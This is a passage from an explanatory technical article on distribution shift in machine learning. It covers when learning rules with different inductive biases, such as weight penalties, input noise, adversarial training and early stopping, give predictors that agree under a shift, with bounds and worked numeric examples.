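# Distribution shift and the equivalence of inductive biases in machine learning

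## Distribution shift, inductive bias and what equivalence means

Machine learning replaces hand-written instructions with a function fitted to examples. An engineer collects inputs with their correct labels, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and a training procedure uses them to produce a predictor. The predictor is a function that returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the examples. In practice, later inputs often come from a different source than the examples, although most of statistical learning theory assumes that the source is the same.

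Let P be the training distribution, the probability distribution that the training pairs of an input x and a label y come from. Let Q be the deployment distribution, which the pairs seen after training come from. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives probability. Under a shift, the support of Q may lie within the support of P or extend outside it.

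At best, training data determine a predictor's behaviour only on inputs like those in the data. Many predictors can fit the data equally well but differ on other inputs, and the training method's inductive bias determines which one is learned. Two methods that look quite different, such as penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs, can produce the same predictor. They can also produce predictors that agree on every input from the training distribution P but disagree on new kinds of input from the test distribution Q. A claim that two inductive biases are equivalent is therefore incomplete until it specifies the inputs on which they agree.

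### How P and Q can differ

The vocabulary for shifts is untidy. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected half a dozen names for the general phenomenon and found definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another. They proposed to sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. That distribution factors in two ways:

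P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes but P(y | x) does not. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then adapted for a new user. The new user receives a different mix of mail, but people largely agree on what counts as spam.

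In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard example, an outbreak in which more people have a disease but its symptoms are the same as before. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a cough. If 1% of people are ill, someone with a cough has about a 7% chance of being ill; if 10% are ill, the chance is about 47%. Under covariate shift, this probability would stay the same.

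Label shift is restrictive enough that one can often correct for it without new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the new label frequencies from a predictor's outputs on unlabelled inputs. The predictor can be inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class, is invertible.

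Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, a reader who welcomed a newsletter in March may mark it as spam in June. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled, and they thought shifts in which both P(x) and P(y | x) change were impossible to solve at the time.

They also define covariate shift as arising only where the input determines the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift as arising only where the label determines the input, as a disease determines symptoms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is looser, and notes that the conditions for both shifts can hold at once. If each input has exactly one correct label, P(y | x) can stay fixed even though the label causes the input. For comparing predictors, it is enough to define each shift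 by which factor of the joint distribution changes.

Subpopulation shift can overlap with any of these types. The data come from several groups whose proportions change while the distribution within each group stays the same. An example is a speech recogniser trained mostly on young voices and then used in a care home. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, represents the training distribution as a mixture Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within group d and q_d is the group's share. The test distribution has the same components but different shares. In one of the datasets, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% accurate on images from Africa, so a change in the proportion of African images alone would change its overall accuracy considerably.

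Koh and colleagues separate this from domain generalisation, where the test groups do not occur in training at all, as when a hospital outside the training set adopts a tumour detector. The distinction is less clear when a group occurs in training but very rarely. For their benchmark, they kept datasets on which performance dropped substantially and set aside others on which it did not, including one on autonomous driving across locations. The benchmark therefore shows that natural shifts can reduce performance, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

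### Inputs outside the support of P

Covariate shift assumes that the correct answers stay the same, so that P(y | x) = Q(y | x), but this constrains Q(y | x) only for inputs to which P gives some probability. For any other input, P(y | x) has no determinate value, and the equation excludes nothing. Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, call the constraint nonbinding in such cases and argue that they are common in computer vision. Their example is a model trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), two datasets with no images in common.

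Suppose a task has two labels and two possible deployment distributions. Both have the same inputs, all outside the support of P, but every input has opposite labels in the two distributions. Both satisfy covariate shift with respect to P and are compatible with the same training data, so more examples from P would not help determine which one a predictor will face. A predictor that is right on 90% of inputs in one deployment is right on 10% in the other, and every predictor averages 50% across the two.

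Methods that weight training examples by how common they are in deployment fail where the training distribution does not cover the deployment distribution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Practitioners usually respond by mapping training and deployment inputs into a shared space of learned features, where the two sets can overlap. But the map itself creates this overlap, and Siry and colleagues note that nothing in the usual objective prevents it from placing deployment inputs of one class on top of training inputs of another. Something other than the labelled data must therefore determine whether the map matches the classes correctly.

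### Learning rules and their inductive bias

A learning rule is a procedure that turns a training set, and possibly some random choices, into a predictor. The standard one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It fixes a class F of candidate functions and a loss that scores each prediction, and returns the function in F with the smallest unweighted average loss on the n training examples:

minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

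The average is an estimate of the risk, which is the expected loss under P. Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning*, divide the gap between the risk of the chosen function and the lowest risk any function could have into two parts. The approximation error comes from considering only functions in F, and the estimation error comes from choosing among them on limited evidence. A shift adds a further gap because the risk under P and the risk under Q generally differ. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, warns that a function that minimises the risk under P can do badly under Q.

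Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses that gap by training against the worst distribution in a stated set U around the training distribution:

minimise over f in F: the largest expected loss under any distribution in U

If U contains only the training distribution, this objective reduces to ERM. For subpopulation shift, the natural U is the set of groups, and Koh and colleagues' aim of minimizing the maximum error over all test groups has this form. The objective protects only against shifts included in U, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones to include.

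ERM and DRO both rank functions by loss, so neither can choose between two functions with the same loss. Such ties normally occur in overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly in many ways. Inductive bias is what leads a learning rule to choose one predictor over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) cites his 1980 definition, which counts as bias every ground for preferring one generalisation to another except its consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins widen the term to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower sense is better for comparing learning rules because it isolates their preferences by holding the fit to the data constant.

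They illustrate this with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table from two examples: a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that prefers size and colour to shape concludes that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that can use only shape concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit both examples, but they give opposite answers for a small blue sphere.

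In that example, the bias is a restriction on which features the learner can use, or a preference among them. Gordon and desJardins call a restriction on the available hypotheses a representational bias, and a preference for the order in which they are searched a procedural bias. A neural network has both, and they are hard to separate in practice. The architecture determines which functions are available and which are easy to express. A penalty in the objective, for instance on large weights, favours some functions that fit the data over others. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step, reaches some minima of the loss and not others. The initialisation sets its starting point, and the order of the data influences its path. Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm and is not written into the objective. In *From Approximation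 to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) accordingly studies a coupled system of representation, training dynamics and statistical selection, rather than a class of functions alone.

Siry and colleagues measured how much the starting weights can matter. They trained the same architecture twice on the labelled house numbers of SVHN, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then classified each MNIST digit by a vote among the 50 house-number images nearest to it in the network's feature space. Accuracy was 56% from the random start and 84% from the pretrained one. The pretrained features gave only 25% accuracy without any training on house numbers, so the advantage came from how the starting weights changed the result of that training, not from the pretrained features alone.

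Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is another way to supply a preference that the original examples lack. Siry and colleagues trained a network with a standard method for aligning the two sets of features, and it scored 15% in the harder direction, from MNIST to SVHN. Randomising the colours of the digits and backgrounds raised the score to 60%. The handwritten digits contain no evidence that colour is irrelevant to a digit's identity, so that knowledge came from the experimenters.

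An inductive bias is different from "bias" in fairness research, where the word means a systematic disadvantage for some group of people. An inductive bias is neither good nor bad in itself, and no learner can generalise without one. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that standard models often perform poorly on under-represented demographics, and which groups a model fails may depend partly on which of several fitting rules it learned. But a model can also disadvantage a group because the data misrepresent that group, and choosing a different rule that fits the data equally well would not fix that. Statisticians also use "bias" to mean that an estimate differs from the true value on average. "Sample selection bias" is a flaw in data collection, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues list among the causes of shift.

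### Kinds of equivalence

The inductive biases of two learning rules given the same training set can be equivalent in several senses, which differ greatly in how much of the equivalence still holds after a distribution shift.

In the strictest sense, two learning rules are equivalent if they return the same function. Their error rates are then equal under any input shift or concept shift. If the rules make random choices, this equivalence can mean that they return the same predictor for the same random choices, or only that they return each predictor with the same probability. In the second case, a run of one rule can still differ from a run of the other, just as two runs of a single random rule can.

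Equality on the training distribution P is a weaker relation. It can mean that two predictors have little or no disagreement under P, or only that they score alike. Their disagreement under a distribution is the probability that they give different outputs on an input drawn from it. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can err on separate inputs and so disagree on 10% of all inputs. If Q draws only from the 5% of cases that one classifier gets wrong, that classifier's accuracy falls to 0% and the other's rises to 100%. A benchmark that reports only accuracy under P cannot distinguish this pair from two copies of the same model.

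Equality up to a constant is common in theoretical work. It means that some quantity expressing one rule's preferences, such as a penalty, a description length or an accumulated loss, stays within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the same quantity for the other rule, whatever the target. How informative this is depends on how large the constant is compared with the differences that decide between hypotheses. If two measures of description length always agree to within 100 bits, they will rank a 1,000-bit hypothesis and a 5,000-bit one in the same order, but they may rank a 40-bit hypothesis and a 60-bit one in opposite orders and so lead to different predictions on new inputs.

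Last, two learning rules can be equal on average over targets, meaning that each beats the other on some problems and the wins and losses cancel. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners are equal in this sense when every possible target is weighted equally. Two rules can be equal in this way even if their predictions never agree outside the training set.

### When agreement carries over

The case of most practical interest lies between identical functions and merely equal scores. Two predictors f and g almost always agree on inputs from P, and we want to know how often they will agree on inputs from Q. Let A be the set of inputs on which they differ, so that their disagreement is P(A) in training and Q(A) in deployment. A bound on Q(A) is useful even if we care only about accuracy. Whatever the labels, the error rates of f and g under Q can differ by at most Q(A), because outside A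 the two predictors are either both right or both wrong.

The simplest bound uses the density ratio dQ/dP, which states how many times more often an input occurs in deployment than in training. Reweighting by this ratio turns an average under P into an average under Q. Tian uses the identity to rewrite the deployment risk as a weighted training risk, and it applies to disagreement just as well:

Q(A) = average under P of (dQ/dP × [1 if x is in A, otherwise 0]) ≤ C × P(A), if dQ/dP is at most C everywhere

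So if the disagreement in training is 1% and C = 5, the disagreement in deployment is at most 5%. The bound requires that Q give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under P. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) states this condition explicitly alongside the bound on the ratio. C is always at least 1, and C = 1 means that there is no shift, as *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) notes. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) shows that, when the ratio is bounded by C, covariate shift also multiplies a predictor's error by at most C, again only if the deployment inputs lie within the support of the training distribution.

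Under subpopulation shift, groups keep their internal distributions and only their shares change, so the density ratio never exceeds the largest factor by which any group's share grows, and C can be set to that factor. A group that makes up 20% of the training data and all of the deployment data gives C = 5. The 5% figure is then reached if the disagreement occurs entirely within that group, because 1% of all training inputs is 5% of the group. Label shift works the same way, with classes in place of groups. If a disease rises from 1% to 10% of patients, C is at most 10. If a group is absent from training but appears in deployment, no finite C exists, because the group's share grows from zero.

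C can be large even when the shift looks mild, as in an example that Moreno-Torres and colleagues use to illustrate covariate shift. The inputs are single numbers in two bell-shaped clusters, both with variance 0.5. The clusters are centered at −2 and 2 in training and at −1 and 1 in deployment, and the label switches around 0. If the two clusters are equally large, the density ratio is e³ × cosh(2x)/cosh(4x), which peaks at e³, or about 20, when x = 0. A training disagreement of 1% could therefore become 20%. The peak is also at the border between the classes, where two classifiers that both fit the data are most likely to differ. If the clusters instead move outward, from ±1 to ±2, the ratio grows without limit in the tails.

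A uniform cap is thus a demanding condition, and theorists have weakened it in two ways. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* replaces the cap with a limit V² on the average of the squared ratio under P, which any ratio capped at V² automatically satisfies. For disagreement, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Q(A) ≤ V × √P(A). With V² = 5 and a training disagreement of 1%, that comes to about 22%, against 5% under the uniform cap. The other way is to set the extreme inputs aside. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* handles unbounded ratios by cutting them off at a threshold and paying for the probability beyond it. Applied to disagreement, the device gives

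Q(A) ≤ t × P(A) + Q(the ratio exceeds t)

If the density ratio exceeds 5 only on inputs that make up 2% of deployment, the limit is 5% + 2% = 7%. The density ratio is still the first tool researchers use. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls it a central quantity in the study of covariate shift.

Where no useful cap exists, an additive bound remains. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of inputs. Since A is one such set,

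Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

Neither bound is always tighter than the other. With C = 5, the total variation distance can be as large as 0.8, in which case the additive bound on disagreement is 81% and the multiplicative bound is 5%. When Q moves a little probability onto inputs that P never produces, the multiplicative bound no longer applies, while the additive bound increases only by that amount. If P and Q have disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the additive bound is also uninformative.

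Ben-David and colleagues, whose variation divergence is twice the total variation distance, had two complaints about it. One cannot estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. And it is stricter than necessary, because it takes in every measurable set of inputs, including sets so irregular that no two predictors under consideration would differ on exactly those inputs. Their remedy was to count only the sets that matter. For a class H of predictors, the HΔH divergence is

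d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value, over pairs h and h′ in H, of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

The divergence is twice the largest possible change in disagreement between any two members of the class when the distribution changes from P to Q. So if f and g both belong to H, their disagreement changes by at most half the divergence. (*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) omits the factor of 2, which makes the limit the whole divergence.) Half the divergence is never more than the total variation distance and can be far less.

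One can also estimate the divergence without labels. One marks inputs from P with 0 and inputs from Q with 1, then looks for the disagreement region that best separates them; the better the separation, the larger the divergence. An exact search is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so Ben-David and colleagues use approximations. The estimate converges at a rate that depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, their formula gives a margin of error of about 0.1 on the change in disagreement, at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of one million, the same margin requires about 20 billion inputs from each distribution. For large neural networks, the divergence is therefore more useful for explaining what matters about a shift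 than for measuring the shift.

The best-known use of the divergence is a bound on error, and the comparison with the bound on disagreement is instructive. Ben-David and colleagues show that

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

where λ is the combined error, on both distributions, of the single predictor in H that does best on the two together. Nobody can compute λ without labels from Q. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that bringing the two sets of inputs closer together may achieve nothing if no predictor in the class does well on both. Disagreement needs no such term, because it does not involve the labels. It is therefore possible to know that two predictors will behave alike under Q while having no idea whether either will be any good.

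### Two features that coincide in training

Let every input consist of two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1. In training they always coincide, half the time as (0, 0) with label 0 and half the time as (1, 1) with label 1. Exactly four functions fit such data perfectly:

| Predictor | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both features are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
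| 1 if either feature is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four functions have the same empirical risk however many examples ERM gets, so ERM alone does not determine which one is selected. If one learning rule's bias selects x₁ and another's selects x₂, the two predictors always agree under P. Suppose that under Q the features differ on 40% of inputs, split equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the rest split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1) as before. The predictors then disagree on that 40%. If the true label follows x₁, the x₁ predictor is always right and the x₂ predictor is right 60% of the time, and these accuracies are reversed if the label follows x₂.

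The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie outside the support of P, so there is no finite C, and zero training disagreement guarantees nothing. The total variation distance is 0.4 and the HΔH divergence of the four-member class is 0.8, so both additive bounds allow up to 40% disagreement, which is exactly what occurs. If the engineer had admitted only functions of x₁, the divergence between P and Q would have been zero, since x₁ equals 1 half the time under both. The survey of domain adaptation theory notes that a single pair of distributions can have quite different divergences for different classes. Restricting the class is a representational bias, and here it removes all ambiguity but risks keeping the wrong feature.

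It makes surprisingly little difference if the features occasionally separate in training. If they separate on 1% of inputs, then C = 0.4/0.01 = 40, the training disagreement is 1%, and the bound is again 40%. In principle, the data can now show which feature matters. But a training set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no separated input, in which case the choice of feature still depends entirely on the inductive bias.

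Siry and colleagues built a version of this with images. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and turned one of ten pixels near the upper left corner grey. In training, the position of the grey pixel always matched the class of the photograph, so either cue predicted the label. In deployment, the two were unrelated and the label followed the pixel. A network trained from random initial weights reached 95% accuracy in deployment, so it had learned the pixel. A network pretrained on ImageNet did worse, though it still made some use of the pixel. The researchers had designed the test to make pretraining fail, expecting it to make the object in the photograph salient and filter out single-pixel detail. Pretraining helped on most of their other, more natural transfers. If the deployment labels had followed the photograph instead, the network that learned the pixel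 would have failed, even with the same training images.

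## Weight penalties, input noise and early stopping

In linear regression, some learning rules that look unrelated return exactly the same function, and a few lines of algebra are enough to check it. The predictor is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one weight for each feature of the input. ERM with squared loss is then ordinary least squares. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

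Here ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the user chooses λ. For w = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the penalty is 25λ. The penalty is an inductive bias written into the objective. Adding noise to the inputs, protecting against small worst-case changes to them, and stopping gradient descent early each have an effect equal or close to that of an explicit penalty, without adding one to the objective.

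### Random noise on the inputs

Suppose the training procedure adds fresh Gaussian noise ξ to an input each time it uses the example, and leaves the label alone. The noise has mean zero and variance s² in each feature, independently across features. The squared loss on the noisy input is

(y − w·(x + ξ))² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

Averaged over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last is s²‖w‖², so the expected loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus s²‖w‖². For w = (3, 4) and s = 0.1, the added term is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Any noise with the same mean, variances and lack of correlation gives the same result, even if it isn't Gaussian.

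Ridge regression with λ = s² and training with noise thus minimise the same function of w on every dataset, so the fitted models make the same prediction on every input. This equality assumes a full average over the noise. A program that makes ten noisy copies of each example minimises only an estimate of that average, so its weights will scatter around the ridge solution.

The two rules agree under every shift, but they don't necessarily do well under every shift. The noisy objective is right for deployments where a less precise instrument measures the inputs but the labels still correspond to the exact values. In the earlier example, two features always coincide in training, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the labels. A small ridge penalty selects roughly (½, ½), because that is the shortest such vector, and noise selects the same weights. When the features differ, both rules predict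 about ½, whichever feature the label follows.

If the noise has a different variance s_j² in each feature, the penalty becomes Σ s_j²w_j², which favors putting more weight on the less noisy features. With s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 0.3 in the same example, the solution moves to roughly (0.9, 0.1). The training data don't determine how to divide the weight between the two features, so the division depends on which measurements the engineer says are unreliable.

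### Noise in neural networks

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the calculation to neural networks. (Tikhonov regularisation is the older and more general name for penalties of the ridge type.) He expanded the network's output around the clean input in powers of the noise. To second order, the expected squared loss increases by

s² × the average of ( ‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y) × Δf(x) )

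where ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to the input and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. (Bishop's printed formula has half of the second term, which makes no difference to his conclusion.) The second term can be negative, so it would make a poor penalty on its own. But at the minimum of the noisy objective, the network's output differs from the average label at x only by an amount of order s². The second term then averages out to that order, and what is left is a penalty on the squared slope.

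For a linear predictor, the slope is w everywhere and all higher derivatives are zero, so the expansion stops and gives the exact result again. For a network, the result is only approximate, and the noise must be small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. Bishop's argument also assumes the limit of large datasets and a network flexible enough to come close to the average label at every input. The two objectives share a minimum but differ elsewhere, so the argument does not cover a run that stops before reaching it.

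Under a shift, it also matters that Bishop's penalty averages the squared slope over training inputs, so it constrains the network only where P has probability. On a finite training set, a very flexible network could fit every label, be flat at every training input, and incur no penalty, however it behaved between those inputs. By contrast, a linear predictor has the same slope everywhere, so penalising it on the training inputs also restricts it far away from them.

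With the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, adding input noise is not equivalent to ridge regression even for a linear model. Bishop's penalty then divides the squared slope of the predicted probability p by p(1 − p). For logistic regression, where p is the sigmoid of w·x, the penalty is ½s²‖w‖² times the average of p(1 − p) over the examples. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, noise penalises large weights mainly through examples near the border between the classes, and hardly at all once p is close to 0 or 1 for every example.

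### Worst-case changes to the inputs

Random noise mostly points in directions that do little harm. Suppose instead that each input may change by any vector δ of length at most r, and that the predictor has to do well against the worst one. For the absolute error,

the largest |y − w·(x + δ)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r = |y − w·x| + r‖w‖

The left side cannot be larger, because w·δ is at most r‖w‖ in size. It reaches that size when δ has length r and points in the direction of w or the opposite direction, whichever increases the existing error. With w = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, r‖w‖ is 0.5. Again the equality holds for every w and every dataset, so training against the worst change and training with the penalty r‖w‖ have the same solutions.

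For squared loss, the worst case is (|y − w·x| + r‖w‖)², so the increase in loss depends on the existing error. If that error is 1 and r‖w‖ = 0.5, the squared loss rises from 1 to 2.25 in the worst case, while random noise with s = 0.1 raises it to 1.25 on average.

The length of δ need not be Euclidean. For any way of measuring δ, the addition is r times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value w·δ can take when δ has length 1. Different measures can rank the same weights differently:

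| Permitted change to an input, with r = 0.1 | Penalty on w | Addition for w = (3, 4) | Addition for w = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most r | r × Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every feature by at most r | r × sum of absolute weights | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Changes to all features add up to at most r | r × largest absolute weight | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) fit the training data equally well, the Euclidean penalty gives no reason to choose between them, since it is the same for both. An engineer who expects every sensor to drift a little should prefer (5, 0), which depends on only one sensor, while one who expects a single sensor to drift a lot should prefer (3, 4). Choosing a norm therefore means choosing, knowingly or not, which shifts to guard against.

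Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a version of this for whole datasets. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. They let the column of values for feature j change by any vector of length at most c_j, with no joint limit across features, and showed that the worst-case length of the error vector is

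‖y − Xw‖ + Σ c_j |w_j|

where X is the table of training inputs, one row per example. The worst change moves each column along the error vector, so the effects of all the columns add up. The error here is not squared as it is in the usual lasso, but the two forms have the same solutions after a change in the size of the penalty. Xu and colleagues use the result to explain the zeros: a feature gets a nonzero weight if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance. They also prove the general rule. If a symmetric norm limits the disturbances jointly, the penalty is the dual of that norm, so one can start from a norm penalty and read off a set of disturbances that it protects against.

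Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) found in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that classification needs more care. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1 and the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero once an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. If every training input can move by up to c at the same time, the worst case is very pessimistic and does not reduce to the usual penalty. They therefore limited the disturbances jointly, for example by requiring that their lengths sum to at most c. Robust training is then exactly equivalent to minimising the total hinge loss plus c times the dual norm of w.

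With w = (3, 4) and a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the total loss rises by 0.5 whether there are a hundred examples or a million. The theorem requires that no linear classifier separates the training data. Some example is then on the wrong side, where the hinge loss is rising, and applying the whole budget to that example produces the full increase. If all the examples were well beyond the border on the correct side, a small disturbance would not change the loss and the equality would fail.

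Their interpretation treats test examples as perturbed copies of the training examples. The penalty then bounds the gap between training and test loss, even if the two sets come from different distributions. Their example is spam senders who change their patterns to get past a filter. They also interpret the common practice of rescaling features to equal variance as an assumption that disturbances are larger in features that vary more.

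### Wasserstein balls

These results concern disturbances of individual inputs. The Wasserstein distance extends them to distributions. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Wasserstein DRO defines U as the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance r of the training data. It moves the inputs themselves, while Group DRO changes only the weights of groups.

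If the inputs may move but keep their labels, the worst-case expected absolute error over U is the average training error plus r times the dual norm of w. Moving an input by a distance d changes its error by at most d times the dual norm, so an average movement of r changes the average error by at most r times the dual norm. Moving inputs in the worst direction reaches this bound. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that the penalty is the radius of the ball times the growth rate of the loss.

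Such a guarantee can be informative even when P and Q have disjoint supports, which make the bounds from the density ratio and the total variation distance uninformative. Suppose that every training input moves by 0.01 in deployment, to a value that never occurred in training. The Wasserstein distance is then at most 0.01, and for w = (3, 4) the mean absolute error can rise by at most 0.05. However, the guarantee covers only predictors whose output changes slowly with the input, and only shifts in which each input keeps its label when it moves. It is also weak for large movements, since at r = 10 it allows the error to rise by 50.

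For squared loss, the result depends on how one averages the distances. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) sets out the two extremes. The 2-Wasserstein distance limits the root mean square of the movements, and the worst-case mean squared error is then

(root mean squared training error + r × dual norm of w)²

When one measures each movement by the largest change in any feature, the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, and minimising this expression is the square-root lasso. That method is appealing in practice because one can set its penalty without knowing how noisy the labels are. The ∞-Wasserstein distance instead limits every movement to r, which gives adversarially trained regression, which minimises the average of (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + r × dual norm)².

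For example, suppose a model with w = (3, 4) has errors of 0 and 2 on two training examples, so its mean squared error is 2. Random input noise with s = 0.1 raises this to 2.25. If each input can move a Euclidean distance of at most r = 0.1, the worst case is 3.25. If only the root mean square of the distances has to stay within r, the worst case is about 3.66, because all the movement can go to the example with error 2.

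With Euclidean movements, the 2-Wasserstein version has the same family of solutions as ridge regression, but the λ that matches a given r depends on the data. Setting the derivatives of the two objectives to zero gives λ = r × (root mean squared error)/‖w‖, as long as the error and ‖w‖ are both nonzero. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the root mean squared error is 1, r = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.02. If r and λ are fixed in advance, the two methods will therefore generally produce different predictors.

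By 2017, researchers had shown such equivalences for a limited list of problems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) lists piecewise-linear convex losses, logistic regression, linear regression and support vector machines. In a linear model, the dual norm of w limits how fast the output can change anywhere. A deep network has no such simple formula, so these exact results do not carry over to it directly.

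### Early stopping and ridge regression

Another 1995 paper by Bishop, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, compared weight penalties and input noise with early stopping, in which training ends before the loss reaches its minimum. He found close similarities among the three methods, and in linear regression these similarities can be quantified.

As the step size of gradient descent shrinks towards zero, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow. On the squared loss, starting from w = 0, gradient flow fits the weight along each eigenvector of XᵀX/n separately. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalue e of each is the mean squared size of the training inputs along it. After time t, gradient flow has fitted a share 1 − exp(−te) of the weight that least squares would give to that direction. Ridge regression with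 penalty λ fits a share e/(e + λ), which is te/(1 + te) if λ = 1/t. The same shares appear in kernel regression, with functions in place of directions.

| te | Early stopping keeps | Ridge with penalty 1/t keeps | Ridge penalty that would match early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95/t |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.58/t |
| 2.5 | 0.918 | 0.714 | 0.22/t |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.0005/t |

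Both methods shrink the fitted weights in directions where the inputs vary little and leave those in other directions mostly intact, but early stopping always shrinks less. The last column shows that no single ridge penalty can match early stopping in all directions unless all the eigenvalues are equal. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that early stopping exactly solves a penalised problem with a separate penalty of e/(exp(te) − 1) for each direction. These penalties depend on the training inputs, so two training sets with the same true relation but different inputs produce different penalties.

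Early stopping and ordinary ridge can therefore make different predictions on the same input. If least squares gives a weight of 1 to a direction with te = 2.5, then for an input 10 units along that direction, early stopping predicts 9.18 and ridge predicts 7.14. The gap grows in proportion to the input, so a shift towards larger inputs can make it arbitrarily large.

What Ali and colleagues bound is the ratio of the two risks. They assume that y = w*·x plus noise of variance σ², where w* is the true weight vector. If a method keeps a share g of a direction in which the true weight is a, its expected squared error in that weight is

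a²(1 − g)² + (σ²/n) × g²/e

The first term is the error from shrinking the true signal, and the second is the error from fitting noise. Early stopping keeps a larger share than ridge does, so its first term is never larger. Its share is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, a maximum reached near te = 1.8, so its second term is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times ridge's. The sum is therefore at most 1.69 times ridge's in every direction, for any true weights and any training inputs.

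That is the worst case the proof allows, and typical differences are smaller. With 500 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, Ali and colleagues found a risk ratio of at most 1.22 along the whole path, and the two methods' lowest risks differed by 0.4%. When they matched the methods by the length of the weight vector instead of by λ = 1/t, the ratio never exceeded 1.005, though they had no theory to explain this closer agreement.

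### When the covariance of the inputs changes

Ali and colleagues extend the bound to predictions on new inputs by assuming an isotropic prior, meaning that the true weights are random, with mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. A short derivation from the same bound and prior shows that the result also covers a distribution shift, although they do not present it that way.

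Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of the training inputs, and let uᵢ be the error in the learned weight along vᵢ. The excess error on a new input x is x·u, which is the sum of uᵢ(x·vᵢ) over all directions. Its square contains products uᵢuⱼ of errors in different directions. Under the isotropic prior these products average to zero, so

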